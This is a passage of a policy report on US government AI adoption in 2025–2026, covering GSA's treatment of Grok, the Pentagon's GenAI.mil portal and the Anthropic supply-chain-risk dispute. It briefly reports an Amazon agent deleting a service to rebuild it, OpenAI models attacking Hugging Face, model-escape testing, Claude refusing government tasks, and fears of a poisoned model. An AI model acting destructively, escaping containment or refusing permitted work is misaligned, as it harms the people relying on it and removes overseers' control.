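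GSA could do both because selling a model and hosting it carry different responsibilities. An agency that buys Grok through the schedule has to authorize it, set it up and answer for how staff use it. On USAi, GSA runs the system and tells agencies that it has handled testing. GSA therefore had good reason to set stricter standards for USAi than for the schedule.

This division of responsibility makes less sense for the buyers. GSA could have given Grok a protective system prompt on USAi and monitored its behavior across agencies. A small agency that buys Grok for 42 cents may not have anyone who knows how to do this, so it is more likely to end up with the "unguarded configuration" that worried GSA's team. There is no public sign that GSA sent the team's report to agencies considering a purchase.

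Some critics wanted the government to stop using Grok altogether. After Grok generated sexualized images of women and children in early 2026, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen made the legal argument for suspension in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*. He wrote that federal AI policy treats approval as provisional, so agencies must suspend a model while they review serious new evidence about it. He rejected the objection that other models also have flaws, because agencies have to judge each product on the evidence about it. He also denied that suspension would be censorship, since agencies regularly drop suppliers that do not meet their requirements.

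Branch argues persuasively that agencies have the power to suspend Grok, but it is less clear that they have a duty to. OMB's rules require an agency to stop a high-impact use if it cannot properly reduce the risks, but they set no similar requirement for a model as a whole. The images also came from Grok's public services, which may have different safeguards from the version agencies buy. Even so, the images are relevant evidence about how carefully xAI tests and controls its products.

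In February 2026, Public Citizen sent OMB a third letter asking it to bar Grok, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. OMB does not appear to have barred it. The Pentagon approved Grok for classified use around the same time, and Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would manage the risks.

GSA does not appear to have announced any later decision to add Grok to USAi, and the 42-cent offer is due to run until March 2027. The only sign of a wider civilian role is weak evidence from September 29, 2026, when Musk reposted a claim that Grok was "helping power" America.gov, a new government AI website. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) went further, stating that Grok was the engine behind the site, but cited only the post. If the claim is true, members of the public may now be using Grok through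 a government website. GSA has not said whether its safety team approved Grok for the site.

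## December 2025 onward: GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for all staff

On December 9, 2025, the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a website that offered Google's Gemini to its whole workforce of about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The department chose, authorized and set up the assistant centrally, while civilian agencies that wanted a cheap chat assistant had to do this themselves. Over the next nine months, the department added newer Gemini models, a tool for building AI agents, and versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

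### The launch and the order to use it

Staff could use the first product, Gemini for Government, to draft documents, ask questions and do research. Google's cloud already held FedRAMP High and IL5 authorization, according to Google Cloud (2025). The IL5 authorization let staff enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. To use the tool, staff needed a military identity card and access to the unclassified network, and a green banner reminded them what they could share (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*).

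eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* traces the portal to Google's July agreement with the department. If that is right, an agreement for prototypes led to a product for the entire workforce in less than five months.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the portal in a memo that told staff to "log in, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". The memo also described Gemini as the first of several applications, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). Some employees first heard of GenAI.mil from a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" and wondered whether someone had hacked their computers.

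Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described plans to use the models for organizational, intelligence and warfighting work in DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). He said the models would move to higher classification levels once three million people had started experimenting with them.

Michael later explained that he had moved so fast because employees already used AI at home but didn't know where to find it at work, and "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). There was a good security reason to give staff an approved tool, since some troops had been using public chatbots for administrative work and might have pasted sensitive information into them. But that was not a reason to tell everyone to use the portal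 before clarifying the rules.

### Training and early reactions

The launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025), promised free training for all employees. Nine days later, people inside the department told DefenseScoop that they had seen no formal training or comprehensive guide, only a ban on uploading personal data. Online training did exist, so they may have meant that it wasn't mandatory or didn't cover military tasks. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* quotes a senior enlisted Air Force leader who refused to use the portal until the department specified which workflows it was for.

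Other early users disagreed about its quality. An infantry corporal wrote standard operating procedures with Gemini and found it covered points he had missed. A reservist got acceptable 60-day training plans, but they lacked the military's doctrinal terms. One senior Army official thought Gemini might be the best model the military had given him. A defense official said colleagues were "furious" that the portal could do less than NIPRGPT, the older military chatbot it was replacing.

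The same defense official also complained that Gemini drew on stored web pages by default. The department had advertised Gemini's connection to Google Search as a way to make its answers reliable. The official called the default "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources, and said the average user would not know to look for the setting that turns it off. Web search can help with public facts, but it may also add outdated or unofficial versions of military rules to answers. Gemini reportedly marks web content, but this helps only users who check.

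Some troops asked who would be responsible if Gemini introduced an error into safety-related paperwork, such as a risk assessment for a rifle range or a weather analysis for a drone flight, and nobody caught it and someone got hurt. The department did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions.

By June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one for every 30 users, and there was a waiting list. Others may have trained online. Michael said the department now had clear policies and appropriate guardrails, and compared the portal to a web browser, which employees can also misuse. The comparison works for banned searches but less well for a tool that writes new text, because an employee can follow every policy and still pass on its mistakes.

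### How many people use it

Google's Karen Dahut said GenAI.mil reached 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month (Nextgov, *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). By early July it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026).

These totals count anyone who has used the portal, and officials have been inconsistent about how often people return. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". In September, another senior official, James Mazol, said that about 500,000 people used the portal almost daily, out of 1.7 million who had ever used it (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). Mazol's figure is more plausible, because Michael's would mean that almost everyone who had tried the portal used it daily. That same week, *GenAI.mil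 saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. Mazol may have been using the July count, which came before the department added ChatGPT and Grok.

Pressure from leadership explains some of the growth. Five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform by early February, and a Navy spokesperson called it "the mandated platform" (DefenseScoop, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*). In April the department's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, described the growth as "organic" and said the department did not prescribe how people used the tools. On the same day Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said the workforce was "pressurized to use it", referring partly to staff losses and extra work from the war in Iran (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026).

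A task force places technical experts in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to help those units fit AI into their work, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*.

Most of the evidence of benefits comes from examples the department chose. Navy Recruiting Command, for instance, built a personnel database in three months instead of several years. Glassman doubts there will ever be "cold, hard metrics" for the overall gain. He also described a short-staffed team that used the portal to write a required report to Congress and told him it was their best in five years. He didn't name the report, so outsiders can't check the claim. Congress relies on such reports to oversee the department, and an undetected error in one could mislead lawmakers.

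### Building agents

On March 10, 2026, Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff create an agent by describing what they want in plain language. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) gives examples such as drafting award submissions, listing action items from a call and breaking a large project into a checklist.

In less than five weeks, staff built more than 103,000 agents and used them about 1.1 million times, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That averages about 11 uses per agent. Since a popular agent can be used thousands of times a week, many of the others were probably experiments that their makers soon dropped. The most popular agents drafted standard staff documents for a person to review, such as reports on lessons learned from an operation.

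Surprisingly, a US official with access to the portal said in September, "I can't build agents," according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The official said the portal also had no API to let other programs use its models and could not work inside an email inbox. The official said that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a personally paid Claude subscription at home.

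Taken literally, the remark about agents conflicts with the department's figures and with the classes on building agents that its task force gave sailors in Hawaii in July. The official may not have known about Agent Designer or had access to it. More likely, the official meant a more capable kind of agent. Agent Designer helps staff automate a sequence of steps within the portal, such as summarizing a file and drafting a memo from it. An agent connected to an inbox could read and answer messages as they arrive and start work in other systems.

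The missing connections slow staff down, but they also limit the damage an agent can do. Breaking Defense cites a case in which an Amazon agent reportedly deleted a software service in order to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. An agent that can only produce a draft cannot delete a service, though its draft can still mislead someone. In September the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said his office was reconsidering how to integrate agents into its work.

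### Security testing of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok

The department announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the portal. OpenAI expected a launch in early July, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026), but ChatGPT Mil did not launch until August 31. Neither OpenAI nor the department appears to have explained the delay.

A former defense official who took part in tests of models for the portal called the process "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Engineers have to find computing power, track users' security conditions, assemble the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. DISA builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could break in or the model could escape. Model escape was an active concern by August, after OpenAI models attacked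 Hugging Face.

Much less is public about the tests before Gemini's launch. The former official described how the department prepares frontier models for GenAI.mil in general, so Gemini may have gone through the same process. Google also had a head start because its commercial cloud already held IL5 authorization, while ChatGPT Mil needed an environment separate from OpenAI's commercial service. The months of work on ChatGPT are therefore weak evidence that it faced stricter tests than Gemini.

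Grok for Government joined the portal on the same day as ChatGPT Mil, after the department had promised it for early 2026. According to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, it came with several reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks" for recording how an office does its work. No comparable account of its testing appears to be public, which matters because the GSA team warned in February about Grok's "unsafe compliance". The department has not said publicly which protections Grok has on GenAI.mil or whether it considered GSA's findings.

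All three products have IL5 approval, which covers the security of the hosting environment, not the accuracy of a model's answers. Officials have sometimes presented it as broader reassurance. For example, a defense official told Breaking Defense, as evidence of the agents' safety, that their IL5 authorization "meets rigorous security controls".

In spring 2026, months after the launch, Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer, praised a department team that was working on "how to evaluate the safety, the trust, the reliability" of work that incorporates AI. His wording suggests that the team was still developing its methods. The National Security Agency also examines model behavior in its search for ways a model might escape, but that work concerns containment, not the quality of answers. There appear to be no published evaluation results for any model on GenAI.mil, nor any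 score that a model had to reach.

OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. They expected staff to use ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Less testing is easier to defend for those uses. But planning and logistics can affect operations, and one OpenAI official suggested that Northern Command could use ChatGPT Mil to allocate resources during a disaster.

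### The pilot to manage classification with AI

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small deployment, within six months, of a separate automated system for making security classification decisions. It will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did not immediately identify the underlying models, and no public information connects ACME to GenAI.mil.

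An August notice about ACME described an existing process with outdated records, high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, thinks automation could reduce mislabeling and help the military share information with allies. But he warns that AI could also make mistakes faster, and that someone might share a wrongly labeled document before anyone noticed. Even correct decisions carry a risk, because an adversary can sometimes work out a secret by combining many documents that are harmless on their own.

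The publicly known safeguards are mostly organizational. The first deployment is small, the Air Force secretary is in charge of it, and the system will expand only if the pilot succeeds. In his memo, Feinberg envisages ACME after that as the "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have historically made. This could mean a database of decisions that people still make, or that AI makes some of them. The department does not appear to have announced a rule that a person must confirm each decision, which would settle the question, or the error rate at which it would stop the pilot.

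### One order and many later changes

The memo in which Hegseth told the whole workforce to start using AI comes closest to a single decision to open GenAI.mil. The security authorization was a separate step, and the department does not appear to have published it or named the official who signed it. The military branches then chose for themselves whether to replace their older tools. The Army kept its existing models, but the Air Force retired NIPRGPT, so its staff would have fewer alternatives if GenAI.mil were withdrawn.

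Officials presented the launch as the first of several stages, not as a trial with an end date. In September, Mazol said frontier models would spread to the secret and top secret networks and to special access programs, which protect especially sensitive projects. The Department of War promised "additional features sequenced over time" for ChatGPT Mil. It had also planned to add Claude, until the dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. None of these announcements specified a test result the department would need before going further.

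Some later changes came without any publicly visible new approval. In April, after several weeks of previews, staff got Gemini 3.1 Pro, eight weeks later than Google's commercial customers. Dahut credited the speed to Google's use of its commercial cloud for government work, which lets the company get its software accredited faster. The agents have an authorization to operate at IL5, but the department has not said whether an official signed a new one for Agent Designer or extended Gemini's. There is also no sign that anyone reviewed the 103,000 agents individually.

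Reviewing most of those agents individually would waste time, but a few could matter more. Early users were already drafting performance reviews with Gemini. An agent whose rankings largely decided promotions would probably count as high-impact under OMB's rules, but its maker or a supervisor would have to notice that.

The department also wants to speed up formal approvals. Stanley said authorizations to operate can take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date, and the department is testing AI agents that would do some of the compliance work (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). The agents could remove a lot of tedious writing, but they would weaken the review if officials began signing documents that no person had checked against the system.

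Limited computing power may slow the expansion more than any approval process does. Stanley said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and he wanted the department to match the size of each model to its task. Emil Michael shares this concern. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to run them.

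## January to March 2026: "any lawful use" and the break with Anthropic

A month after opening GenAI.mil, the Defense Department made rapid adoption of frontier models its general policy. In an AI strategy issued on January 9 (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He also wanted every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use", which would stop developers from prohibiting lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused this term for two uses of Claude. Within two months, President Trump had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products endanger national security systems.

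### The January strategy

The strategy was one of three coordinated memoranda that the department issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Annett and Giordano, in an analysis for the National Defense University, note that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, has argued that the military has long used too little AI. Hegseth's remedy included seven projects, each with six months to produce a first demonstration. One was GenAI.mil. Another, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

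Hegseth told CDAO, the department's AI office, to get new models to users within 30 days of their public release. Buyers were to treat this speed as "a primary procurement criterion". The only other primary criterion was "model objectivity", for which CDAO had 90 days to write benchmarks. Thirty days leaves little time to test a model on military tasks unless the developer provides it before release. The department has not always met the target, and users waited eight weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

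Hegseth wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The strategy's Barrier Removal Board, which Michael was to set up, meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The board cannot waive operational testing of major weapons programs, because Congress requires it by law. But the strategy's wording would let it waive parts of Directive 3000.09, the department's own policy on autonomous weapons, though there is no public sign that it has.

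CDAO also had to measure how quickly the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Hegseth did not ask for a count of errors or accidents. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, so commanders have a financial reason to adopt it. Hegseth argued that frequent field experiments would bring feedback "within days not years", which is an advantage if the experiments are small and someone records the failures.

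### A new meaning for "responsible AI"

In February 2020, during Trump's first term, the department adopted five ethical principles under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" meant that a system had well-defined uses and that the department tested it for them. "Governable" meant that people could switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways.

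In the strategy, Hegseth neither mentioned nor revoked the principles. He told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", he required models to be free of ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful and of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications".

Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that Hegseth wanted to eliminate. That goes a little further than the text, which lists testing and certification as blockers but not ethics. The effect may be similar, because a model could meet both of Hegseth's requirements and still be unreliable.

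The order gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, whether the product was an office assistant or part of a weapon. It also reversed the department's practice of accepting usage policies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The negotiation with Anthropic

The department had asked Anthropic for this term months before the strategy. In autumn 2025, while the two were discussing how to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had demanded permission for itself, its contractors and their subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance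 of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the company already supported 98 to 99% of potential uses, according to PPC Land, but that figure doesn't measure how much the remaining uses matter to the military.

Michael negotiated for the department. In early December he asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged him, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that the two sides later gave starkly different accounts of the conversation.

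In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him on December 4 that the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, he was right to object, since nobody could rely on such a call during a missile attack. Missile defense also shows why the limits were hard to define. A system may have to fire before a person can approve each shot, so a broad ban on autonomous weapons could cover it even if neither side wanted that.

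Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. On January 15, Amodei explained his proposed limits in detail. He said they reflected what Anthropic knew about its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in military operations.

Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei replied to the "all lawful uses" standard by pointing out that US law allows some domestic surveillance. He wrote that the department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

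The private emails remained polite while the public argument grew. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had improperly asked Palantir how the military used Claude in a raid. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

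### The February 24 meeting and two opposed threats

Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth on February 24. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

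Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts for national defense.

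The threats are hard to reconcile. One would exclude Anthropic because its products were dangerous, and the other would force it to supply them because the military needed them. An official could want either to control or to replace a supplier if the military's dependence on it was itself the danger. But that reasoning does not fit a fear of sabotage, because a government that expected a company to tamper with its model would hardly want to force the company to provide one.

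On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. According to O'Brien (2026), he said the company was not withdrawing from the talks but found the department's latest contract language inadequate.

### The department's case

The department argued mainly that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country uses military force. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. A company's executives do not answer to voters, and a general cannot be sure how they would interpret a phrase like "mass surveillance" in an emergency. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control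 over lawful uses.

This was more pressing because Claude had until recently been the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how Michael and other leaders realized the risk of losing access. Michael worried that the model might refuse to work during an operation. "I need someone who's not going to wig out in the middle," he said, according to The Republic.

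Some evidence supports this worry. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that the model's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. But the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 came from the commercial version, and Claude Gov refuses less often.

An "any lawful use" clause changes what a developer may forbid but not how it trained the model, so the clause would not prevent an unexpected refusal, which any developer's model might produce. Realistic tests and a second supplier would give better protection. Michael also wanted a second supplier. He told a podcast in March that he needed "redundancy" and wanted every developer to accept the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. In September he said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whether or not there had been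 a dispute, according to Vincent.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said that it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic sought to ban, which were mass surveillance of Americans and the use of weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News (2026). If so, the two bans would have restricted the military little in practice. The department objected to letting a supplier set limits at all.

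### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. Amodei said in an interview broadcast by WBUR (2026) that AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. He was also concerned about oversight, because using an army of drones that choose their own targets removes soldiers who might question an order.

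A developer is well placed to make the argument about reliability because it sees how its models fail. But the department can also test models, and it has data on military tasks that Anthropic lacks. The argument may also weaken as models improve, so a temporary limit with agreed tests would be a possible compromise. There is no public sign that the department offered such a compromise or said how reliable a model would have to be.

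The government can already obtain many kinds of data about Americans without a warrant, but in the past, few people had the time to combine them. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei argued that AI can now assemble harmless-looking location records, browsing histories and social connections into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and can do so for the whole population. This argument against surveillance does not depend on Claude's failings, because a more capable model makes such surveillance easier.

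The two sides disagreed about how much the law already prevents. The Pentagon argued that existing rules prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Amodei thought that some forms of mass surveillance were still legal. If he is right, "any lawful use" offers the least protection where the law has fallen behind.

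Congress would be better placed than a company to close this gap, because it answers to voters and can bind every supplier. Anthropic could limit only its own product, and the department could buy another company's. That makes Anthropic's limit a weak safeguard for the public, but it also undercuts the claim that the company had a veto over military operations.

### The orders of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Defense Department and other agencies with similar needs six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during that time.

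Hegseth posted his own order on X a little over an hour after Trump. He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its own payroll. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed such a broad ban.

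Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two laws, one about national security systems and one about government information technology more generally. The government had never before labeled an American company this way, according to CBS News. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an account of the finding under the law on government information technology. Courts have since split over whether the orders were legal, and Anthropic is seeking a rehearing of the ruling against it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

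### The four-page memorandum

The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2, the first business day after Hegseth announced it. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. He wrote that the department would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also warned of "drift", the possibility that the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

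The memorandum raised serious risks but did not explain how Anthropic could cause any of them. As the district court noted, the company has no access to a model once it is deployed, and a deployed model is static, so it does not drift.

The government later argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. That is possible in principle, and the department's tests of new models might miss it. Michael said on the podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it hallucinate or ignore instructions. But the same danger exists with every developer whose model the department cannot fully inspect, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models of this kind.

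The government viewed Anthropic differently because it did not trust the company. Michael wrote that the risk had grown from a manageable business negotiation into a national security threat. He cited the company's insistence on its limits, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its question about a military operation. He also accused it of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained this accusation by referring to the December 4 discussion about calling for exceptions.

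Amodei wrote harshly about the department in an internal memo that leaked in early March. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that he apologized for it. The memo leaked the day after the designation, so the leak could not have been a reason for the designation.

The review was not independent either. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract. He later said that his office had taken over this work for AI after a reorganization. The Next Web reports that, according to financial disclosures, he had also held stock in Anthropic's rival xAI. This does not prove that the investment affected his judgment, but it was another reason to have someone else do the assessment.

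Hegseth had to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures" would not be enough. He did, but the court found no evidence that the department had considered any. One obvious alternative was to end the contract and accept Amodei's offer to help with the transition. On the morning of March 4, before Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

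### The 180-day removal order

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. These included systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. The court dates her memo March 5, while CBS News dates it March 6.

Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. This requirement was narrower than Hegseth's post because contractors could still use Claude in unrelated business. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative". A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

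The department had therefore declared Claude an unacceptable risk while planning to use it for up to six more months, including in a war. A gradual withdrawal made sense for a tool that people relied on, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic might sabotage an operation at any moment. The withdrawal also took longer than the 180 days Davies had ordered. On September 10, more than a week after that deadline, Michael said about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

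### How civilian agencies dropped Claude

Most civilian agencies had no transition period, and several acted within hours of Trump's post. That Friday, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. GSA also terminated its OneGov agreement with the company. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and given the reason "Per POTUS". On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a pending request to authorize a Claude model.

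More agencies followed the next week. Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks, and several offices in the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products. Veterans Affairs suspended Claude "until further guidance", a step that would be easier to reverse. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains nuclear weapons, paused work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. It is unclear whether the orders interrupted any safety work like the Energy Department's earlier evaluation of an Anthropic model.

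The court's account contains little evidence that agencies assessed the effects of cutting off Claude before doing so. The closest thing to an assessment came from the Department of Health and Human Services, which announced that it would disable Claude and on March 2 told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Other agencies may have done similar work that did not reach the court. But an agency that cut off access within hours of a social media post had little time to find out which tasks would stop or which projects staff would lose.

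The government's lawyers described the removals as "internal IT housekeeping" involving "optional AI models". That may fairly describe removing a chat assistant that staff had used for only a few months, but it fits less well where contractors had built Claude into products for agencies. One of Anthropic's partners, for example, switched to a competing model for its work under a Food and Drug Administration contract.

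Replacing Claude with another model can change an application's results even if the rest of the software stays the same, so an agency would have good reason to test the application again. But OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI did not become binding until April 3, so before then they did not require agencies to check the replacement.

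## March to November 2026: what the courts decided about the Anthropic ban

On March 9, Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Defense Department's decision to exclude Claude from its systems. The rulings concern different laws, so both are in force. Civilian agencies may use Claude, but the military and its contractors may not use it for defense work.

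### Two laws, two definitions and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress passed 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains had exposed military networks to attack. It passed 41 U.S.C. § 4713 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers other agencies too.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
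|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Defense secretary | Heads of agencies |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Definition of supply chain risk | The risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
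| Notice to the supplier | No requirement in the law itself | Before the decision, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
| Where to challenge a decision | Ordinary federal courts | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under both laws, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

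"An adversary" suggests an enemy, and in 2012 the department's own instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". "Any person" can include a friendly American supplier. Those words settle only who can pose a risk, and each definition also lists what that person must be likely to do. Both lists begin with sabotage and malicious functions, but the last item on each is open to argument. A developer that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks is hardly sabotaging it, but a court might say that the developer "manipulates" how the product works.

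Only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to file a separate petition there, which Hickey (2026) described in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The broader California lawsuit covered the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's post forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

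### The first orders, in March and April

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked all three measures. She found that Anthropic was likely to win on its free speech and due process claims, and that the government had not shown the company's conduct met the 2010 definition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She wrote in her opinion, reposted as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that the measures would have prevented the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude from being a defense contractor.

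The injunction restored the situation that existed before Trump's order. It did not require the department to use Claude or stop the department from lawfully moving to another supplier. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 without seeking an emergency stay, and the appeals court later put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

Lin's order did not affect the designation under the 2018 law. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that designation while the case continued, and on April 8 Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. It did agree to hear the case quickly.

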